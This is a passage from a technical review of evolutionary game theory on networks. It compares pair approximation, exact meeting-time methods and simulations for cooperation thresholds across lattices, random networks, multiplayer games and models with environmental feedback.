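| 8 | 8 | 9.33 | 8.23 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.25 | 10.38 |

The formula also accounts for a discrepancy in the 2007 simulations with two networks. Cooperation there needed a cost-to-benefit ratio lower than predicted, by about 0.018 with 100 individuals and 0.0035 with 500. For a single network with eight neighbours, the exact shifts are also 0.018 and 0.0035. Population size therefore seems to explain nearly all of the error in pair approximation here, and correlations beyond pairs very little.

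If everyone has at least N/2 neighbours, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. Under pairwise comparison, the competitor is one step away, so the condition becomes b(t₂ − t₁) > ct₁, or −b > (N − 1)c. This can't hold when b and c are positive, so the exact calculation agrees with pair approximation.

Allen and colleagues credit Taylor, Day and Wild (2007) with an early version of the formula for networks where every position is equivalent, such as lattices. *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (2011) proves it for any network where everyone has the same number of neighbours. This result is more general than the derivation by pairs because triangles of neighbours don't enter the formula. A lattice and a random network where everyone has eight neighbours have the same threshold for the donation game under weak selection.

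In a finite population, the cooperators' starting positions also matter. *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs* (2016) gives a threshold for every starting arrangement. A careful arrangement can have a lower threshold than a random one, but no arrangement helps cooperation under birth-death updating.

### When individuals have different numbers of neighbours

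The method of Allen and colleagues works for any network, including those where links differ in strength. On a star, where one hub has links to many leaves, cooperation is never favoured, although the rule b/c > k would suggest a threshold of about 2, the average number of neighbours. This is because every walk with an odd number of steps leads from the hub to a leaf or from a leaf to the hub, so t₃ equals t₁. Joining the hubs of two large stars with a single link lowers the threshold from infinity to 2.5, although the average number of neighbours hardly changes.

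Strong ties between pairs help cooperation most. In a large population where everyone has five neighbours, the threshold is 5 if all ties are equal, but falls to about 1.9 if each individual has one tie ten times as strong as each of its others. The threshold depends on the chance that an individual's chosen partner chooses it in return. For many large networks, it is 1 divided by a weighted average of this chance.

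Allen and colleagues calculated thresholds for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 individuals. In 71% of them a large enough benefit could favour cooperation, and the threshold was always above the average number of neighbours. The gap was small in some real networks. Among physicists who had written papers together, the average was 6.5 and the threshold 6.6. In a network of family, friends and coworkers from the Framingham Heart Study, the average was also 6.5, but the threshold was 7.96. The average number of neighbours is often a fair first guess at the threshold, but it isn't a reliable lower limit, because a cluster of many large stars with all their hubs linked has an average of 2 and a threshold of 1.5.

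### Mutation loosens the ties

These thresholds apply in the rare-mutant limit. Allen and colleagues also give an exact condition for any mutation rate under weak selection, which replaces the meeting times with the probabilities that no mutation has occurred since two individuals' common ancestor. The table shows the resulting thresholds for a very large random network where everyone has four neighbours. An offspring that mutates takes a random strategy, and the threshold is the benefit-to-cost ratio above which cooperators make up more than half of the population on average.

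| Offspring that mutate | q(C\|C) − q(C\|D) | Threshold b/c |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.33 | 4 |
| 1% | 0.33 | 4.08 |
| 10% | 0.28 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 0.13 | 10.1 |

Mutation at a rate of 1% makes hardly any difference on this network. In the tag and phenotype models, by contrast, the threshold depended on the number of mutants per generation in the whole population. In the phenotype model, the common ancestor of two matching individuals may have lived N/2 generations ago, which leaves plenty of time for mutations. On this network, two neighbours who resemble each other by recent descent are only about two replacements away from their common ancestor.

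Mutation can reduce cooperation much more when selection is strong. Ichinose, Satotani and Sayama (2018), in *How mutation alters the evolutionary dynamics of cooperation on networks*, simulated about 1,000 individuals with four neighbours each, who updated by pairwise comparison with β = 10. The game was a very mild Prisoner's Dilemma, equivalent to a donation game with a benefit about 200 times the cost. Cooperation survived, which it couldn't do under this rule if selection were weak. When individuals switched strategy by mistake in 1% of updates, the share of cooperators fell from 0.58 to 0.41 on a random network and from 0.55 to 0.28 on a square lattice. Ichinose and colleagues attribute the loss to mutants that break up clusters of cooperators, and suggest that clusters on a lattice expand less easily because they are more isolated. At this strength of selection, a defector inside a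 cluster has a large advantage over the cooperators around it, so one mutation can affect many individuals.

They also tried to summarise the dynamics with a single curve showing how fast cooperation rises or falls on average at each share of cooperators. The curve predicted the final shares well on networks where everyone had four neighbours. On scale-free networks, where a few hubs have many links, it predicted 14% cooperators with mutation, but the simulations settled at about 47%. The share of cooperators does not show whether the hubs are cooperating, so the average misses another correlation, between an individual's strategy and its number of neighbours.

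Such networks can also make the effect of mutation less regular. McAvoy and Wakeley (2022), in *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory*, compare cooperators who provide a separate benefit to each neighbour with cooperators who produce one benefit and divide it among their neighbours. When individuals have different numbers of neighbours, changing the mutation rate can reverse whether selection favours cooperation and alter which kind of cooperation does better. Modellers can't assume for every network that mutation only reduces the resemblance between neighbours, as it does in the simplest case.

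### What the exact method can compute

*The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026), a review, describes the exact method in three steps. First, the update rule determines a general condition for success, which compares individuals at certain distances. Second, the payoffs determine which meeting times the condition needs. Third, the modeller finds those times by solving a system of linear equations for a particular network. A new network requires repeating only the last step, and a new game the last two. The donation game needs only the meeting times of pairs, but more complicated payoffs can require the times at which three or more lineages meet.

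The last step takes the most computation because it has one equation for every pair of individuals, or about 500,000 equations for 1,000 individuals. Wang and colleagues write that a personal laptop doesn't have enough memory for populations of this size, and that the largest population in the literature had about 5,000 individuals. A laptop can easily simulate a lattice of 160,000 individuals, however.

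How severe this limit is depends on the algorithm. Each individual has only a few neighbours, so nearly all the coefficients in the equations are zero, and a program that stores only the nonzero ones needs far less memory. Using an approximate solver of this kind on a 2011 laptop, Allen and colleagues needed 12 seconds for networks of 1,000 individuals and two minutes for 2,000, with four neighbours on average. Solving times were less predictable for larger networks. On a computing cluster, the solver took 25 minutes for a Facebook network of 4,039 people and 23 hours for the physicists' network of 4,159.

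The assumption of weak selection is a harder limit than computing time. Allen and colleagues found that their thresholds remained accurate in simulations where cooperating lowered fitness by 2.5%. But they also cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can answer the general question for every strength of selection. Wang and colleagues show the effect of stronger selection on a lattice of 10,000 individuals with payoffs (1, 0, 1.7, 0). At a selection strength of 0.01, the population drifts almost as if payoffs didn't matter, until one strategy takes over. At 0.1, cooperators and defectors form shifting patches and coexist, so the chance of one strategy taking over no longer describes the outcome.

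## When pairs of neighbours are not enough

Pair approximation predicted the threshold for the donation game almost exactly, partly because selection was weak and the benefits an individual received from different neighbours added up. When either condition fails, the prediction depends more on the guess used to close the equations.

The guess concerns three individuals in a row, X, Y and Z, where Y is a neighbour of both X and Z. Pair approximation takes the chance that they have the strategies s, s′ and s″ to be

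p(s, s′) p(s′, s″) / p(s′),

where p(s, s′) is the frequency of neighbouring pairs with those strategies and p(s′) is the frequency of s′. As before, X's strategy tells us nothing about Z's once we know Y's.

### Strong selection on a square lattice

Hauert and Szabó (2005), in *Game theory and physics*, simulated the donation game on a square lattice where each player has four neighbours and updates by pairwise comparison. Selection was strong (β = 10, with the payoff for mutual cooperation set to 1). Cooperators died out once the cost c exceeded 2.1% of the net benefit b − c, whereas pair approximation predicts a limit of 29%. Cooperation therefore needed a benefit about 48 times the cost in the simulations, compared with 4.5 times under pair approximation.

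Near the extinction threshold, cooperators survive in a few small, drifting clusters. Pair frequencies measure how often a cooperator's neighbour cooperates, but not the sizes and shapes of these clusters. As the cost rises on the lattice, the share of cooperators falls as the distance from the threshold raised to the power 0.57, so the decline gets steeper as they approach extinction. The pair approximation wrongly predicts that the share falls to zero in a straight line.

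Hauert and Szabó repeated the simulation on a random network where each player has four neighbours, as on the square lattice. Cooperators did better on the random network. Pair approximation can't reproduce this difference because its equations describe a network only by the number of neighbours. On a square lattice, two adjacent players have neighbours who are also adjacent, which forms a loop of four players. The approximation ignores such loops, which are rare in a large random network.

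### Players who can stay out

The two networks differ even more when players can refuse to play. *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation* (Szabó and Hauert, 2002) adds a third type, the loner, who always earns 0.3, as does anyone paired with one. Otherwise, two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns T from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are zero. The three types form a cycle in which defectors exploit cooperators, loners earn more than defectors who meet each other, and cooperators who meet each other earn more than loners. In a well-mixed population, everyone ends up a loner.

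Pair approximation predicts that the cycle's behaviour changes as the temptation T increases from 1 to 2. The table compares the predicted thresholds with simulations on two networks where every player has four neighbours.

| | Loners survive above | Shares oscillate above | Oscillations end in extinction above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair approximation | 1.049 | 1.467 | about 1.85 |
| Random network | 1.039 | 1.485 | about 1.82 |
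| Square lattice | 1.026 | never | never |

The approximation also reproduces the size of the oscillations on the random network, but on the lattice it predicts oscillations in the overall shares that don't happen. At T = 1.5, for example, the shares of the three types settled on a lattice of 360,000 players but kept cycling on a random network of 500,000. Players on the lattice still go through the cycle, but distant regions are out of step, so their changes cancel in the total.

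Very few long-range links are enough to synchronise them. When Hauert and Szabó rewired 3% of the lattice's links at random, keeping four neighbours for everyone, the whole population began to oscillate once c was more than about 24% of b − c. A network whose local structure is almost that of a lattice can therefore oscillate as a random network does.

The approximation does well on random networks with loners and badly without them. Hauert and Szabó note that it is generally least reliable near an extinction threshold, where correlations extend over long distances. It probably succeeds with loners because they keep all three types common over most of the range.

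### Larger blocks

An obvious remedy is to track the frequencies of larger blocks of sites and estimate only those of still larger blocks. Szabó, Antal and colleagues (2000), in *Spatial evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game with three strategies and external constraints*, tested this on a line of players with two neighbours each. At each step, a random player becomes a cooperator with probability p, as if a government had compelled it. Otherwise it picks a random neighbour and copies it if that neighbour earned more.

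On a line, a defector always earns more than a cooperator next to it, so defection spreads like an infection. A defector recovers at rate p and converts cooperating neighbours at a rate of (1 − p) times the share of its neighbours that cooperate. At the threshold where defectors die out, this share equals p/(1 − p).

If strategies were independent, all the neighbours of a rare defector would cooperate, and the threshold would be p = 1/2. Pair approximation predicts that half of them cooperate, which gives p = 1/3. The actual threshold is 0.233, so only about 30% of them cooperate. Defectors cluster more than pair approximation predicts, which leaves them fewer cooperators to convert. Szabó and colleagues' approximations came steadily closer to the simulations as the blocks grew to seven sites.

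Approximations that use larger blocks of sites can still predict a qualitatively wrong outcome. In simulations of the full model, tit-for-tat players died out at every positive p, but approximations using blocks of up to four sites predicted that they would survive alongside cooperators and defectors when p was small. The predicted maximum share of tit-for-tat fell as the blocks grew, bringing the predictions closer to the simulations.

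The number of possible configurations grows quickly with block size, which limits how large the blocks can be. With three strategies, a line of four sites has 81 configurations and a three-by-three block on a lattice has 19,683. Wang, Li and Wang (2023), in *High-Accuracy Approximation of Evolutionary Pairwise Games on Complex Networks*, reduce the number of variables by recording how many of each player's neighbours defect, but not which ones. If everyone has four neighbours, this takes ten variables, one for each combination of the player's own strategy (cooperate or defect) and number of defecting neighbours (zero to four).

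Wang, Li and Wang compared their method with pair approximation and with simulations of 10,000 players. On ring networks, where players are linked to the nearest few on each side, their method was closer to the simulations in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift than pair approximation, which mostly predicted too much cooperation. For some payoffs in Snowdrift, the simulated share of cooperators was much lower than the well-mixed value, and only their method reproduced this. On scale-free networks, however, their method predicted too little cooperation. They attribute this to clusters of cooperators that extend beyond a single neighbourhood and protect the players inside.

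### Neighbours who know each other

Many of a player's neighbours on these rings are also neighbours of each other, which creates triangles. Pair approximation is inconsistent in triangles because it treats a shared neighbour as two different individuals. In the previous section's example, each player has four neighbours and 10% of players cooperate. If a cooperator and a defector are neighbours and share a third neighbour, pair approximation gives that third player a 40% chance of cooperating as the cooperator's neighbour but a 7% chance as the defector's neighbour.

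Triangles affect public goods games, although they don't affect the donation game under weak selection. In the usual public goods game, which *Public goods games on any population structure* studies, each individual forms a group with its k neighbours and also joins the groups those neighbours form. Each cooperator puts c into the pot of every group it belongs to. Each pot is multiplied by r and shared equally among the group's k + 1 members. An individual therefore gains from its neighbours' neighbours as well as from its neighbours.

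*Inertia in spatial public goods games under weak selection* (2023) writes this payoff in terms of random walks. Let s_n be the chance that an individual n random steps away cooperates. The average payoff per group is then

c[(r/(k + 1)² − 1)s₀ + 2kr/(k + 1)² s₁ + k²r/(k + 1)² s₂].

Under the death-birth rule, competitors are two steps apart. To find out whether cooperators gain, we compare s₀ with s₂, s₁ with s₃, and s₂ with s₄. By the previous section's method, these three differences in a large population are proportional to 1, 1/k and 1/k + (k − 1)𝒞/k². The term in 𝒞 comes from walks that return to their start in three steps, which is possible only by going around a triangle. 𝒞 is the clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of an individual's neighbours that are neighbours of each other. The donation game needs only the first two comparisons, so triangles never enter its threshold.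 Adding up the three terms for the public goods game gives the condition

r > (k + 1)²/[k + 3 + (k − 1)𝒞].

This condition is the large-population case of an exact formula for networks where every position is equivalent, given in *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information*. Pair approximation gives the same condition without the term in 𝒞. Wang and colleagues use this omission in their 2026 review to illustrate the limits of pair approximation. The table shows how it changes the thresholds on three lattices.

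| Neighbours on the lattice | 𝒞 | Pair approximation | Exact | Well-mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 3.57 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 6 | 2/5 | 5.44 | 4.45 | 7 |
| 8 | 3/7 | 7.36 | 5.79 | 9 |

With four neighbours there are no triangles, and the approximation is exact in a large population, despite the loops of four that made it less accurate under strong selection. With eight, it overstates the required return by 27%. Triangles help cooperators here because an individual's groups overlap. Much of what a cooperator contributes to its neighbours' groups goes to individuals it also meets directly, who are more likely than others to be its relatives.

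### Payoffs that depend on three or more strategies

In this public goods game, each contribution still has the same effect however many others contribute, but many group benefits do not work this way. In the volunteer's dilemma, one cooperator is enough to provide a benefit B to the whole group, and each further volunteer loses C without adding to the benefit.

Pair frequencies don't determine the share of groups that get the benefit. Suppose groups have three members, half of the population cooperates, and any two members of a group cooperate independently of each other. If all three members are independent, 7/8 of groups get the benefit, because one group in eight has no cooperator. Now suppose that a quarter of groups contain only defectors and the rest have two cooperators, with each member equally likely to be the defector. Any two members still both cooperate a quarter of the time,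 as under independence, but only 3/4 of groups get the benefit. If we swap the strategies, so that a quarter of groups contain only cooperators and the rest have one cooperator, any two members are again independent, but every group gets the benefit.

The algebra shows where the missing information comes in. Let x, y and z be 1 for members who cooperate and 0 for those who defect. The group gets the benefit if 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)(1 − z) is 1. Multiplied out, this is

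x + y + z − xy − xz − yz + xyz.

The average of the last term is the frequency of groups with three cooperators. Selection depends on how these payoffs compare with those of competitors, who may be outside the group, so the calculation includes another strategy. When the payoff contains a product of three strategies, the exact method can therefore require the meeting times of four lineages.

The number of structure coefficients, which measure how much weight a population structure gives to different groups, grows too. A two-player game with two strategies needs only one. Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024) point out in *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* that a game with two strategies in groups of k + 1 players needs as many as k. They extend pair approximation to any number of strategies in such games, but only for networks without triangles.

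### Where the group approximation works

In *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016) used pair approximation to estimate these coefficients under the death-birth rule and weak selection, with each individual playing a single game with its k neighbours. They asked when one cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than one defector is to take over a population of cooperators.

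In the volunteer's dilemma, whether cooperation is favoured depends on one coefficient, the weight given to groups in which everyone has the same strategy. With three neighbours, this weight is 25% in a large well-mixed population, where cooperation is favoured if B/C is above 4. In the network approximation the weight is about 31%, and the threshold falls to 3.2. The predicted advantage of networks shrinks as neighbourhoods grow. The network threshold is 4.46 with four neighbours, 6.72 with six and 8.82 with eight, compared with 5, 7 and 9 in a well-mixed population.

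Peña and colleagues tested these predictions by simulating ten million invasions per setting, in populations of 100 with w = 0.01. The approximation agreed well with the simulations on random networks. On lattices, and on rings where everyone has at least four neighbours, cooperators needed a higher benefit than predicted. With six or more neighbours, they needed a higher benefit than in a well-mixed population, so in this game these structures made cooperation harder, although the approximation predicted that they would make it easier.

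The predicted advantage was so small (2% for eight neighbours) that a modest error was enough to reverse it. Still, Peña and colleagues call the result counterintuitive, because under the same update rule and weak selection, a network always does at least as well as a well-mixed population of the same size when benefits add up. They attribute the discrepancy to loops. Pair approximation thus underestimates cooperation in the public goods game with overlapping groups and overestimates it in the volunteer's dilemma, so any correction for clustering must take the payoffs into account.

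*Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* starts instead from groups, represented as links that can join more than two individuals. In one example, a public goods game, each additional contribution is δ times as valuable as the one before. In a well-mixed group of five with δ = 1.2, contributing when everyone else defects is worthwhile only if the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c is above 5. When everyone else contributes, the threshold falls to about 2.4. Between these values, universal defection and universal cooperation are both stable. No set of separate two-player games with constant benefits and costs can produce this pair of thresholds.

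### Families within groups

Hisashi Ohtsuki's theory of higher-order genetic associations handles such games by counting the families in a group. Three members drawn from a group all cooperate with probability x, the share of cooperators in the population, if they belong to one family and share a strategy by descent. The probability is x² if they come from two unrelated families and x³ if they come from three. The frequency of cooperating trios is the average of x, x² and x³, weighted by how often each case occurs. For pairs, the same reasoning uses only relatedness, but trios, quartets and larger sets each need their own probabilities.

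*Ancestral social environments plus nonlinear benefits can explain cooperation in human societies* (Kristensen, Ohtsuki and Chisholm, 2022) applies the theory to a hunt by groups of eight. The hunt succeeds if at least five members take part. In one example, participants earn 2 and free-riders earn 3 if the hunt succeeds. If it fails, participants lose 1 and free-riders earn nothing. Offspring compete in one global pool, so relatives don't compete with each other locally.

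When cooperators are rare, a cooperator's only cooperating companions are members of its own family. Its hunts therefore succeed only if its family makes up at least five of the eight hunters. It earns 2 from a successful hunt and −1 from a failed one, so rare cooperators increase if more than a third of their hunts succeed.

We can't predict from relatedness alone whether cooperation spreads. If every cooperator's family provides exactly four of the group's eight members, a random companion is a relative with probability 3/7, or 43%, but no hunt succeeds and cooperators die out. If the group is instead a single family 40% of the time and otherwise consists of strangers, relatedness is slightly lower, at 40%. But cooperators then earn 0.2 on average while defectors earn nothing, so cooperation spreads.

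In Kristensen and colleagues' models, groups form by recruitment, and cooperation does best when a single leader recruits its own kin, because all the recruited relatives then belong to one family. If every member recruits, the group contains several families, and in large groups even the largest family makes up a very small share. They also found that cooperation depends on the population's history. Cooperators invade if the tendency to group with kin is strong enough, and they may then persist after it weakens or even disappears. A population that loses cooperation needs much stronger kin grouping to regain it than it needed to keep it.

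### Hamilton's rule with more terms

Higher-order associations also raise the question of whether Hamilton's rule still holds. Its usual form, rb > c, assumes that helping has a fixed cost and benefit. Biologists often extend it to other cases by defining b and c as the slopes in a linear regression that predicts an individual's number of offspring from its own behaviour and its partner's. The resulting rule always gives the correct direction of selection.

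Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, argues that this correctness is not a reason to prefer the rule. A regression that leaves out the partner altogether also gives the right direction, but nobody would use it to explain altruism. He derives a whole family of rules, one for each statistical model of fitness, and recommends the one whose costs and benefits stay constant as the population changes. For two partners whose behaviours interact, it is

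r₀₁b₀₁ + r₁₁b₁₁ > c.

The new benefit, b₁₁, arises only when both partners cooperate, and r₁₁ is the corresponding association.

The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs (3, 0, 5, 1) shows how this works. Let p be 1 if a player cooperates and 0 if it defects, and let q be the same for its partner. The player's payoff is 1 − p + 4q − pq, so c = 1, b₀₁ = 4 and b₁₁ = −1. For players who always cooperate or always defect, r₀₁ is the assortment a, and r₁₁ is the chance that a cooperator's partner cooperates, a + (1 − a)x. The rule becomes

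4a − [a + (1 − a)x] > 1,

which is the same as (3a − 1) − (1 − a)x > 0, the condition from the first section. The classical regression would describe the same game with a cost and a benefit that depend on x. With independent partners, the cost would be 1 + x and the benefit 4 − x, so cooperating would seem to become almost twice as costly as cooperators took over, although no payoff had changed.

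Van Veelen extends the rule to more than two individuals, which adds terms. The journal *eLife* assessed the paper as valuable but "not entirely new", and Queller had already proposed the version with one interaction term. In the commentary *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, Allen (2025) welcomes the greater realism but points out that the method doesn't predict the outcome of selection, because, as in the classical regression, one has to know how many offspring each individual had before fitting the coefficients.

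The general rule identifies which correlations matter for a given game, but it does not replace a closure. A modeller still has to work out r₁₁ and its higher-order counterparts from how individuals reproduce and meet. Applying the classical rule to a nonlinear game hides the missing correlations, which then appear as changes in b and c.

### When the game changes with the players

*Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback* (Betz, Fu and Masuda, 2026) compares independence, pair approximation and simulation in a model where each link between neighbours has its own environment, either rich or depleted. On a rich link, the neighbours play a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs (3, 0, 4, 2). On a depleted link, the payoffs are (5, 1, 3, 0), and cooperating is better whatever the neighbour does. Links between cooperators tend to become rich, which makes defection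 attractive, and links between defectors tend to become depleted, which makes cooperation attractive.

At each step, with probability ω, a randomly chosen individual's links may change their environments. Otherwise, a randomly chosen individual may copy a neighbour by pairwise comparison, under strong selection. The mean-field description has four variables: the share of cooperators and three that describe the depleted links. The pair approximation has six equations, one for each of the three kinds of pairs in each of the two environments.

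If environments change much faster than strategies, the feedback can be described by averaging the payoffs. With the probabilities used in most of the simulations, about 27% of links between cooperators are depleted, compared with 56% of mixed links and 70% of links between defectors. The average payoffs are then (3.55, 0.56, 3.44, 0.60), which is a Stag Hunt with a threshold of about 31% cooperators.

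This agrees with the results for ω = 0.7. In the mean-field description, populations that start with at most 20% cooperators end in full defection, and those that start with at least 40% end in full cooperation. Simulations of 1,000 individuals, all connected to each other, did the same. When they started with 30% cooperators, the result varied between runs, as expected so close to the threshold.

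On a random network where everyone has ten neighbours, cooperation increased from every starting point, even from 1%. Pair approximation predicts this, while the mean-field description still predicts two possible outcomes. On a random network where everyone has four neighbours, the population moved towards a mixture of the two types, as pair approximation predicts, but more slowly than predicted. Pair approximation makes the same prediction for the square lattice, where the agreement was weaker, as Betz and colleagues expected because the lattice has many short loops.

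Pair approximation is more misleading when environments change slowly. At ω = 0.05, the mean-field description predicts an endless cycle between nearly full cooperation and nearly full defection. For ten neighbours, pair approximation predicts a smaller, faster, but still endless cycle. The simulated oscillations had about the period it predicted, but they died down. With four neighbours, on both the random network and the lattice, pair approximation correctly predicts that the oscillations die down and that cooperators settle at about 57%.

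Short loops are unlikely to explain the error with ten neighbours, because a large random network has few of them. Random fluctuations in a population of 10,000 may contribute. The simulated curve is also an average over ten runs, and if the runs gradually fell out of step, the average would be damped even if each run kept oscillating. Plotting the runs separately would show how much damping occurs within each run.

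In the fully connected population at the same ω, both approximations fail because they assume an infinite population, not because of correlations between neighbours. They predict cycles that come very close to full cooperation and full defection without reaching either. In the simulated population of 1,000, the last few individuals of the rarer type can die out by chance, and every run ended with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting after at most one cycle. Tracking larger blocks would not correct this. At ω = 0.15 with slightly weaker selection, where the predicted cycle stays further from the two extremes, the simulated population kept oscillating with about the predicted amplitude and period.
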